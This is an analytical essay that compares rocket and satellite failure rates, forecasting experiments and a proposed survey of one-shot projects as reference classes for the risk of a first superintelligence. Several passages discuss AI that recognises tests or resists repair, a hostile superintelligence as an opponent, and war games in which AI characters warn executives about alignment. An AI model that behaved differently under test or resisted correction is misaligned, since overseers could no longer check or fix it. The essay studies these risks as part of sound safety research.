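*Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020* (2025) applies this method to more recent satellites. A Weibull distribution fits the results best:

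R(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here R(t) is the share of satellites still working after time t, λ sets the timescale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If k is below 1, a satellite is most likely to fail when it is new. Engineers call this "infant mortality" and usually attribute it to faults in design or assembly, which tend to cause failures early. In an invented example where k is 0.5 and 4% of satellites fail in their first year, about 8% will have failed after four years, compared with 15% if the risk were constant. An earlier version of the study, *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020* (2023), found that satellites had generally become more reliable over the thirty years.

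Missions beyond Earth orbit fail more often. *Statistical Reliability Estimation for Deep Space Satellites* (Grile and Bettinger, 2023) found relatively low reliability and a high rate of early failure among deep-space craft from 1991 to 2023. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* also found early failure in the combined record from 1958 to 2022. Space Odyssey Hub, a website with a calculator for mission success, gives a success rate of about 50% for all Mars missions and 80–90% for modern ones with backup systems. These figures are rough and the source is weak, but they suggest that the failure rate depends heavily on whether the earliest attempts are counted.

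### First flights and later flights

A rocket's first flight is largely a true first try, because no ground test reproduces the whole flight. The Space Review checked the first orbital attempt of each rocket family and found that slightly more than half had succeeded, although many people said after SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in 2006 that most new rockets fail on their debut. The Space Review also published a reply arguing that it was unreasonable to judge modern rockets by those of the 1950s, when essentially nobody knew how to build one.

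Seradata's *Analysis and Data* covers a narrower class, brand-new rockets launched from 1990 to about 2013, excluding modified versions of older ones. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises buyers of launches, treats small rockets as a separate class. Two other counts include every flight, whether or not the rocket was new. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) covers American launches, and Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* covers launches worldwide for one year.

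| Reference class | Flights | Share that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of rocket families up to 2006 | 48 | 44%, and 4% partly | The Space Review |
| First flights of brand-new rockets since 1990 | Not given | 50% | Seradata |
| Second flights of the same rockets | Not given | 30% | Seradata |
| First flights of brand-new rockets since 2000 | 10 | 30% | Seradata |
| First flights of small rockets | 11 | 36% | The Aerospace Corporation |
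| All US orbital launches, 1980–2015 | 795 | 6.5% | Go and colleagues |
| All orbital launches in 2024 | 259 | 3% | Slingshot Aerospace |

Josef Aschbacher, head of the European Space Agency, has said that a heavy rocket has a 47% chance of a major anomaly on its first flight, according to European Spaceflight. Two of Europe's first five Ariane models failed on their first flights. Seradata interpreted the lower failure rate since 2000 as a sign that new rockets were improving, but ten flights are too few to show this. If the true rate were still 50%, there would be about a 17% chance of three or fewer failures in ten flights.

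The failure rate also depends on the definition of failure. Of the 52 US launches that Go and colleagues count as failures, 31 never put their payload into orbit, 13 reached the wrong orbit, and eight reached the right orbit but not as planned, or with a damaged payload. Counting only the first group would cut the rate from 6.5% to 3.9%. Companies sometimes define success much more loosely. In 2025 the first Spectrum rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace fell back to Earth in flames after about 30 seconds. Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* reports that Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success".

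Rockets clearly become more reliable after their first few flights, partly because engineers find and fix faults. Selection also raises the average, because companies stop flying rockets that keep failing. Suppose that half of all new designs fail 80% of the time, the other half fail 5% of the time, and nobody fixes anything. The average failure rate would start at 42.5% and fall to 5% once the bad designs had disappeared. More attempts don't guarantee success. The Soviet N-1 moon rocket failed on all four of its flights.

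Engineers also tend to underestimate the risk of early flights. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely found that new rockets have failed early significantly more often than formal risk analysis predicted. Such an analysis normally adds up the risks of a mature rocket, after testing and experience have removed many of the early faults. Cross and Vesely propose starting from the historical record of first flights instead.

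Experience across the whole industry seems to help less than experience with one design. Worldwide, according to Jacklin, 75% of orbital launches failed in 1958 and about 10% in 1965. But the failure rate averaged 6.1% from 2000 to 2017, the same as for the whole period since 1975. Jacklin suggests that each new rocket restarts the learning curve. Go and colleagues likewise found that American launch errors continued at a fairly steady rate from 1980 to 2015, probably because engineers kept changing the rockets.

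About half of those American errors were in manufacturing, assembly, quality checks, repair or software, and about a third were design flaws. Only the design flaws include cases where engineers had failed to understand the physical conditions. This weakens the idea that new machines fail mainly because of physical conditions their builders did not foresee, although an ordinary software mistake can just as surely end a mission, as it did for Viking 1.

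### Whether organisations learn from failure

If people learn mostly from failures, a project that cannot survive a serious one loses its best source of lessons. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, used rocket launches to compare learning from failure with learning from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

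They illustrate this with two space shuttle flights. In 2002, foam insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. The following year, foam struck Columbia, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. A commission then recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to study near misses and small failures instead of waiting for a disaster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

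The statistical finding is open to doubt. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that a common method in this field can indicate learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. In one example with six failures, each earlier failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant.

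The false result comes from the way the counts of successes and failures grow. Every attempt between the second failure and the third succeeds, so the third failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. The same happens in every stretch that ends in a failure, so accumulated successes appear to raise the risk. But the risk over the whole series is flat, so the regression can fit the data only if accumulated failures appear to lower it. A second flaw makes the results look significant about half of the time, when chance alone should do so only 5% of the time.

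Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this approach. They did not reanalyse its data, and they say that extra variables in a study may reduce the first problem. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, looking at how one operation's outcome affected the next few, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The journal that published their paper gave it an award in 2026. The judges, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), thought that close studies of individual organisations are more informative here than large samples unless researchers correct the flaw.

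Madsen and Desai may still be right, but someone needs to reanalyse the launches before anyone can rely on their percentages. The two shuttle flights are better evidence for a narrower point, that an organisation can fail to learn from a clear warning because nothing terrible happened. This matters for AI because anyone who expects people to learn from weaker systems is counting on developers to take near misses seriously.

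### Wagner's estimate for a naive team

Yudkowsky estimated that a team that thinks software updates have solved its problems has less than a 10% chance of landing a space probe. Wagner tried to work out the odds for this hypothetical team, which is clever and well funded but never thinks seriously about what could go wrong. Wagner would give it a 20–40% chance of building a working CubeSat. Landing a probe on the Moon or Mars is much harder, because the team also needs a lander and an upper stage (the part of the rocket that fires in space to send the probe on its way).

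1. About 60% of genuinely new upper stages since the 1980s have basically worked the first time.
2. A naive team would be only a fifth to a tenth as likely to succeed, so its chance is 6–12%.
3. A lander is about three times as hard, which makes the chance 2–4%.
4. If success at one task is independent of success at the other, the chance of both is between 6% × 2% and 12% × 4%, or about 0.1–0.5%. Wagner settles on "maybe 0.3%".

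None of these inputs is a proper count. The 60% comes closest, because it describes real rockets, but Wagner got it from ChatGPT. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the answer.

| Input | Wagner's value | Basis | Changed to | Chance of landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New upper stages that work first time | 60% | ChatGPT's estimate | 50%, as for brand-new rockets | 0.08–0.33% |
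| Naive team's chance relative to a normal team's | 1/5 to 1/10 | Guess | 1/2 | 3% |
| Difficulty of the lander | 3 times the upper stage | Guess | The same | 0.4–1.4% |
| Connection between the two tasks | None | Guess | Any team that can build the lander can build the stage | 2–4% |

Changing the guess about naivety raises the middle of Wagner's range about tenfold, because the guess enters the calculation twice, once for the upper stage and once for the lander. Replacing the input closest to data barely changes the result.

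One way to check the model is to remove the discount. A normal team would then have a 60% chance of success with the upper stage and a 20% chance with the lander, or 12% for both. That looks low compared with the success rate of about 50% for Mars missions, although many of those missions were orbiters or used rockets that had flown before.

Every version in the table stays below 10%, which supports Yudkowsky's figure. But this is largely because he and Wagner define the team by its failure to prepare. Nobody has counted such teams, and whether AI companies resemble them is part of the dispute.

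### Which class a first superintelligence belongs to

One commenter on the essay recalled the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's point that nothing is truly unique and people can usually learn something from similar cases. This is hard to apply to a first superintelligence, which would be similar to several groups of cases at once.

Someone could describe a new AI system as the next product of an industry that has already released many, and compare it to all orbital launches in 2024, 3% of which failed. Someone else could describe it as a one-off design from a field where builders vary greatly in experience and care, like Jacklin's small satellites, 29% of which failed completely. A third person could describe it as a new kind of machine running at full power for the first time, like a brand-new rocket, and those have failed on 50% of their first flights. Each description is accurate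 but incomplete, and the highest failure rate is about sixteen times the lowest.

More launches would give a more precise failure rate for ordinary launches, but no more reason to think that a superintelligence is like one. With eight failures in 259 launches, the statistical uncertainty in the failure rate runs from roughly 1.6% to 6%. A hundred times as many launches with the same share of failures would narrow it to between 2.9% and 3.3%. The dispute in The Space Review was also about which cases are comparable, since both sides could look at the same list of first flights and still disagree about whether the 1950s belonged in it.

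Data can help researchers choose between reference classes when the cases differ in the feature that people disagree about. For example, researchers can compare new rockets with old ones and novice builders with experienced ones, and both differences matter a great deal. But no rocket has recognised a test or resisted repair, so researchers cannot use launch records to estimate how much those features would change the odds of failure.

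Failure also means something different in the two fields. Most failed satellites and rockets stop working, and an AI that did the same would be disappointing but harmless. Yudkowsky fears an AI that works extremely well in pursuit of the wrong aims. Hardly any of the failures counted here resemble that, so their rate would not be a good estimate of the risk he describes, even if the space and AI projects matched perfectly in novelty and experience.

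About half of brand-new rockets have reached orbit on their first flight, so difficult new machines don't always fail the first time. But competent professionals can't assume that a first attempt will probably go well because they have tested the parts and calculated a low risk. NASA's risk analyses underestimated the risk of early flights, and even in 2024, after almost seventy years of experience, the launch industry lost about one rocket in 32.

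## Forecasting tests and the case for a systematic survey of failures

People have to judge which past cases a first superintelligence would resemble, because launch records cannot settle the question. Researchers have tested how well people forecast from past cases, mostly by asking about human conflicts whose outcomes the researchers could check. People did somewhat better when they followed a set procedure for comparing cases, but were still wrong more than half of the time.

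### Forecasting how real conflicts ended

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran the main tests. They used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and a 1975 dispute over the Euphrates, in which Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam and Iraq ran short of water. They chose obscure conflicts or disguised the names so that forecasters would not know how they ended. For each conflict, forecasters picked one of three to six possible decisions. In the water dispute, for instance, Iraq might declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria might release more water. Random picks would be right 28% of the time on average.

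Experts who relied on their own judgement forecast decisions in conflicts only slightly better than students did. In Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), experts got 32% of their 106 forecasts right, and students got 29% of their 169 right. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less.

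The same study tested a simple form of reference-class thinking. Some students had to imagine 100 situations like the one described and estimate how many would end each way. Others picked the most likely ending. Both groups were right 33% of the time, so imagining a reference class did not help people who had no data about one.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, then had experts use real past cases:

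1. The expert reads about the conflict and lists similar conflicts from the past.
2. The expert rates how similar each one is.
3. The expert notes which of the possible decisions matches the way each past conflict ended.
4. An administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the ending of the most similar case.

The last step keeps the experts from choosing a conclusion and then finding cases to fit it. With this procedure, 46% of forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not help.

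In Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), the most accurate forecasts came from students who acted out the conflicts. Each student played one of the parties, and the decision they reached together counted as the forecast. The table compares the methods on the same eight conflicts. The number of forecasts for structured analogies comes from Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), which gives a success rate of 45%.

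| Method | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theory experts | 101 | 31% |
| Conflict experts using their own judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Conflict experts using structured analogies | 60 | 45–46% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

The 14-percentage-point advantage of structured analogies over unaided experts could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 16 points when every forecast is treated as independent. The forecasts weren't fully independent, since the same experts made several each and all the forecasts concerned the same eight conflicts. The experts also worked by email, so the researchers couldn't control how long they spent or what they looked up.

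The 60% figure comes from a smaller group, and those experts may have done well because they knew more about such conflicts. Direct experience may matter, and few of the people who compare AI to Mars Observer have it. Jackson Wagner, the former aerospace engineer, is an exception.

The evidence for role-play is stronger, because role-play beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. An earlier round, Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), gave a similar figure of 64%, though five of its six conflicts were also among the eight. Armstrong remarks in *Assessing Game Theory* (2012) that forecasting studies rarely find such a large improvement. He is not a neutral judge of his co-author's work, and other researchers need to test such an unusual result on new conflicts.

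In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes role-playing war games about AI run by the AI Futures Project. In several of them, the AIs told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The executives refused because a competitor would get ahead. Green's results are a reason to take these refusals seriously as a forecast of what executives would do under pressure. The games are much weaker evidence about the AIs, since people decide what the AI characters want and whether they give an honest warning. Outsiders also could not yet check whether different players would reach the same result, because the project had not published its rules. When a reader asked for them, Kokotajlo replied that the project should have published them long ago.

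### How people choose a precedent

In structured analogies, experts still choose the cases, and irrelevant details can affect that choice. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) describes three small experiments. In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In the third, 42 politics students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis. Their recommendations changed depending on which historical episode the crisis resembled in irrelevant ways.

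Political leaders facing real wars may be no better. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) uses interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how the United States decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Three precedents mattered most. Two suggested that America should fight: Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Korea in 1950, when American troops went to war to stop a communist invasion. The third was Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when the French lost the battle that ended their own war in Vietnam, and it suggested that America would lose too.

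Khong argues that officials used these comparisons to work out what to do, as well as to defend what they had already decided. If so, a bad analogy can do harm before anyone makes it public. Shira Hornstein's *Afghanistanization* (2021) applies Khong's work to the Obama administration, which often compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. According to Hornstein, officials probably relied on two mental shortcuts, choosing a case that looked similar on the surface and one that came easily to mind.

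The cases that come to mind tend to be unusual. In the experiments reported in *The least likely of times* (2005), some people had to recall an example of a certain kind of event, and others had to recall an untypical example. The two groups' examples were equally untypical, but only the first group made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a similar event in future. The second group, who knew their examples were untypical, seem to have allowed for this.

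Those experiments were about feelings, and an engineer estimating a failure rate may think differently. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution, which is to say when a case was picked because it was a disaster. Drawing cases from a list instead of from memory is a better remedy.

### What already exists

A systematic survey of one-shot projects would include both successes and failures. Its organisers would fix the rules for choosing and describing cases before looking at the outcomes. They could then see which features, such as unrealistic tests, are associated with irreversible failures.

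Several projects do part of this. The satellite and rocket databases include successes, but each covers a single kind of machine. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* covers many fields, but almost all of its cases are disasters. Hatz searched systematically and published the rules for what to include, but searched only for research papers about one analogy. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems but leaves out systems that caused none, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

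The research group AI Impacts has done some of the closest work. It has looked at how often technologies jumped suddenly ahead of their earlier progress, which bears on how much warning people might get. In a 2015 case study that Hatz reviews, its co-founder Katja Grace examined how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep nuclear fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Grace concluded that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. This kind of case is useful for a survey because it concerns people who saw a danger early, and its outcome is neither a clear triumph nor a disaster.

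Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this kind of survey, though one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay came close by asking how much similarity to past work improves the chance of success.

### Deciding what counts as a case

The organisers would first need to choose a unit to count. A workable choice is one attempt by one group, starting when the group could no longer undo a serious failure. For a spacecraft this is the launch, and for a country at war it might be the day the main attack begins.

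The choice of unit can reverse a result. Viking 1 completed its planned 90-day mission and lasted six years, so it counts as a success if the unit is a mission but as a failure if the unit is a software update. Yudkowsky points out that reactors of the type used at Chernobyl ran for many years in total before one exploded. Such explosions are very rare per year of operation, but if the unit is a reactor design, this design failed. Organisers who chose the unit after seeing the results could get almost any failure rate they wanted.

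They should also record whether each attempt failed and whether anyone could put it right. Galileo's main antenna failed, but engineers saved most of the mission. Without such cases, the survey could not show what separates a recoverable failure from a final one.

### Drawing the cases

The cases should come from lists compiled for another purpose. These might cover every first flight of a new rocket, every mission to another planet, every first-of-a-kind nuclear reactor and both sides of every war in a standard catalogue. The organisers would draw cases from each list at random, which would bring in many projects that nobody has written an essay about.

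A random sample gives a failure rate, but it is inefficient where failures are rare. If 3% of attempts fail, 100 random cases will contain about three failures, too few to learn from. The organisers could instead take every failure on the list and match each with a success from the same field, with a similar date and cost.

Matching has a price. Half of the cases are now failures because the organisers arranged it that way, so the survey can no longer say how often such projects fail. It can only compare features. Suppose it finds 50 failures and 50 successes, and that tests missed some important condition in 30 of the failures but only 15 of the successes. The odds of failure are then 3.5 times as high when the tests missed something:

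(30/20) ÷ (15/35) = 3.5

A project's risk of failure also depends on the base rate, which has to come from another source. In a field where 10% of attempts fail, these numbers imply a failure rate of 18% for projects with the poor tests and 6% for those with the better ones. Where half fail, the rates are 67% and 36%.

### A sheet for describing each case

Coders, the people who read about each case and describe it, would fill in the same sheet for all of them. They would judge what people knew and had done when the attempt began, on a scale from 0 to 2:

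| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Repeat of a proven design or plan | Large changes to a known one | New kind of undertaking |
| Realism of tests | Whole system, in conditions of real use | Only parts, or only some conditions | Important conditions untested |
| Repair channel | Works despite any likely fault | Some likely faults would disable it | None |
| Speed | People can respond well before a fault becomes final | About as fast as the fault | Slower than the fault |
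| Opponent | None | One that follows a fixed plan | One that can study the plan and change its own |
| Understanding | Established theory predicts the behaviour | Theory predicts some of it | Mostly trial and error |
| Warnings | Specific warning, and people acted on it | No specific warning on record | Specific warning, and people set it aside |

The coders should not know how each case ended, because of the hindsight effect that Fischhoff found. One researcher would prepare a file for each case from documents written before the attempt began, and remove the names. Two other people would then code each file separately.

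This won't work for famous cases, because anyone who reads about a country building forts on its border with a stronger neighbour in the 1930s will think of France. Green and Armstrong used obscure or disguised conflicts, and threw out a forecast if the person recognised the real situation. A survey could do the same, but it would lose the cases that people argue about most. Using AI models to code the cases would be cheap, but their training data probably includes the outcome of any well-documented case.

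Agreement between the two coders is a check on whether the sheet means the same thing to different people. The simple share of matching answers is misleading, because coders who give nearly every case the same score will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders answer yes or no to whether a repair channel existed, and agree on 80% of cases. If each says yes half of the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.6, which is fairly good. If each says yes 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero, and their answers are worthless as a measurement.

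The organisers should publish the sheet, the list of cases and their planned calculations before anyone matches the scores to the outcomes. People on both sides of the AI dispute should also publish what they expect the survey to find. Otherwise each side can explain any result afterwards.

### Trying the sheet on four cases

The following rough coding covers three failures and one success, which comes from the same war as one of the failures. Everybody knows how these cases ended, so the coding breaks the rule about outcomes and can only test whether the sheet is usable.

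| Feature | Viking 1 update, 1982 | Mars Observer, 1992 | France, May 1940 | Germany, May 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Realism of tests | Unclear | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Repair channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 2 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warnings | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | Contact lost for good | Contact lost for good | Defeat | Victory |

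France and Germany have almost the same scores but opposite outcomes. Both used partly tested methods against an opponent that could adapt, and both set warnings aside. In Germany's case, leading generals had thought the attack a gamble. Germany scores slightly better on tests because it had used its tanks in Poland the year before. The outcome of a war depends on how the two sides compare, but this sheet describes each side alone. Wars need a separate analysis, or at least an extra row for relative strength.

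Every case scores 1 for novelty, so that row cannot explain any differences between the cases. This is a serious fault, because the dispute about AI centres on novelty. A better sheet would have coders list how each attempt differed from earlier ones and say which differences had been covered by a test, though this still would not show which differences mattered most.

The score for speed depends on which fault the coder has in mind. On Mars Observer, a slow leak left months to respond, if anyone could have detected it, while a burst fuel line left seconds, so a coder who knows about the burst line will give a 2. It would be fairer to rate the time people needed to notice a problem and respond, which coders can work out without knowing what went wrong.

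In the row for warnings, a simple scale cannot show whether acting on a warning was an improvement. Mars Observer gets the safest score there because JPL acted on a lesson from Viking, though the precaution may have caused the loss of the spacecraft.

Warnings are also easier to find after a disaster. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the same conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical solution too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid those conditions. But the control room did not display the number they needed to do this, and a computer in another building had to calculate it. People know about such reports because the reactor exploded. Fewer people have probably searched the files of reactors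 that never did, so ignored warnings will look more typical of failures than they are. To correct for this, researchers would have to search the records of successes just as thoroughly.

### How many cases the survey needs

For a sample of independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error on a failure rate is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of cases. The margin is widest when half of the cases fail, as in this table. The last column is for comparing two equal halves of the sample, such as well-tested and poorly tested projects.

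| Cases | Margin on the overall failure rate | Margin on the difference between two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 percentage points | ±36 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±20 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±10 |

Thirty cases are enough to show whether failure is rare or common, but far too few to show which features matter, unless a feature makes an enormous difference. With 100 cases, a survey could detect a gap as large as 35% versus 65% in failure rates, but would often miss smaller ones.

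Margins of error are wider when cases are related. Suppose 100 cases come from 20 programmes with five attempts each, and outcomes within a programme have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 cases provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the margin of error on the overall rate grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

If none of the seven features had any real effect and the organisers tested each one at the usual 5% level, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would look important. They could reduce this risk by naming in advance the one or two comparisons they care about most, or by looking for patterns in half of the cases and checking them in the other half. They could not test most combinations of features, because seven features with three possible scores each can combine in 2,187 ways, and even a survey of 400 cases would have no examples of most of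 them.

### An opponent smarter than its makers

No case in the survey would involve an opponent more intelligent than the people who made it. The top score for an opponent goes to a human army, so a hostile superintelligence would need a higher score than any past case can have. Yudkowsky would probably also give a first superintelligence a 2 each for novelty, tests and understanding. Few past projects would match those scores, partly because sensible engineers avoid such projects when a failure would be final.

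The survey therefore couldn't estimate the chance that a superintelligence will cause a catastrophe. It might still support a more limited argument. If projects that were easier in every respect that matters often failed, the harder project would be at least as likely to fail. Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to make this kind of argument.

That argument works only if AI has no important advantage that the earlier projects lacked. Two possible advantages are help from weaker AIs and the fact that an AI that simply stops working does no harm. Someone could therefore treat the survey's failure rate as a minimum only if they had already accounted for these differences by other means.

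The objection that no human precedent can bear on superintelligence applies equally to the three cases in Yudkowsky's essay. Someone who accepts it can still use Mars Observer and the Maginot Line to explain the idea, but not as evidence.

### Missing records and shared assumptions

Drawing cases from lists reduces the bias towards famous disasters but doesn't remove it. Governments keep some projects secret, and companies may never announce projects they abandon. Even among satellites, which are easy to count, Swartwout could not determine the outcome of more than a quarter of the missions in one sample.

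When some outcomes are unknown, the organisers can still give a range for the failure rate. If 40 out of 100 attempts failed, 45 succeeded and 15 are unknown, the failure rate is between 40% and 55%. A conclusion that holds at both ends of that range doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. Projects that never got onto any list are harder to account for, because nobody knows how many there are.

Coders who share an assumption will make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them does not show that they are right. People who worry about AI might choose coders who readily attribute failures to poor understanding, and an AI company might choose coders who rarely do. The best protection is to have each side nominate half of the coders and to publish the files so that anyone can code them again. The size of any gap between the two groups' scores would also be a useful finding.

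The choice of which cases to list can build in an assumption before anyone rates them. Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* applied structured analogies to climate change and treated it as a case of public alarm. Its keywords include DDT and global cooling. Someone who asks how past alarms turned out will collect many false ones. Climate scientists could say that their forecasts belong with other predictions from well-tested physics, which have a much better record. Rating the cases carefully cannot correct this, because the disagreement is over which category the new case belongs to.

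The same could happen with AI. A survey of "warnings about new technology" would find many scares that came to nothing, and a survey of "unprecedented engineering projects" would find many failures. It would be better to survey several lists that each side considers fair and report the results for each list separately.

### What each side should expect to see

Yudkowsky says that nobody has ever got anything like aligning a superintelligence right on the first try. To test this, the organisers could count how many of the attempts that score 2 for both novelty and understanding succeeded. One clear success would refute the claim as he words it, but a high failure rate would still support his general view. If such attempts succeeded about as often as familiar projects, he would have to argue entirely from what is special about AI.

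Marks and Christiano expect work on weaker systems to lower the risk substantially, so they should predict that projects with realistic tests fail much less often than projects without them. Similar failure rates, with enough cases to rule out a large difference, would count against their view. A large difference would support it only if AI can also be tested realistically, which is harder when a model recognises that it is being tested.

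The survey could also help with Kokotajlo's point about repeated critical tries. Some programmes face several in a row, such as a series of crewed flights that each use a different spacecraft. If programmes that survive the first attempt nearly always survive the second, one shared cause probably accounts for most of the risk. If surviving the first attempt doesn't change the odds of surviving the second, the risks are closer to independent.

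Even a small survey could separate two predictions that are far enough apart. Suppose a pessimist expects 80% of very new and poorly tested projects to fail, and an optimist expects 40%. The organisers find 30 such projects. The table shows how strongly different results would favour one prediction over the other:

| Failures out of 30 | Which prediction the result favours |
|---|---|
| 15 | The optimist's, by about 440 to 1 |
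| 18 | The optimist's, by about 2 to 1 |
| 21 | The pessimist's, by about 107 to 1 |

These ratios cover only the past projects. A pessimist who loses this bet should be less confident that new and poorly tested projects usually fail, but could still believe that AI is much harder than any project in the set.

The survey should record costs as well as failures, because a company that crashes several rockets may have decided that crashing them is cheaper than getting the first one right. In a discussion of *The rocket alignment problem part 2*, a commenter grants for the sake of argument that deploying powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as building a rocket that flies correctly the first time, with twice the thrust of anything tested before. The commenter then asks how much more that rocket would cost than one whose builders could crash a few first. In the commenter's view, an extra 10%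 would be manageable, and double the cost would be a problem but far from a reason to expect doom. At ten times the cost, people would have to solve a hard political problem.
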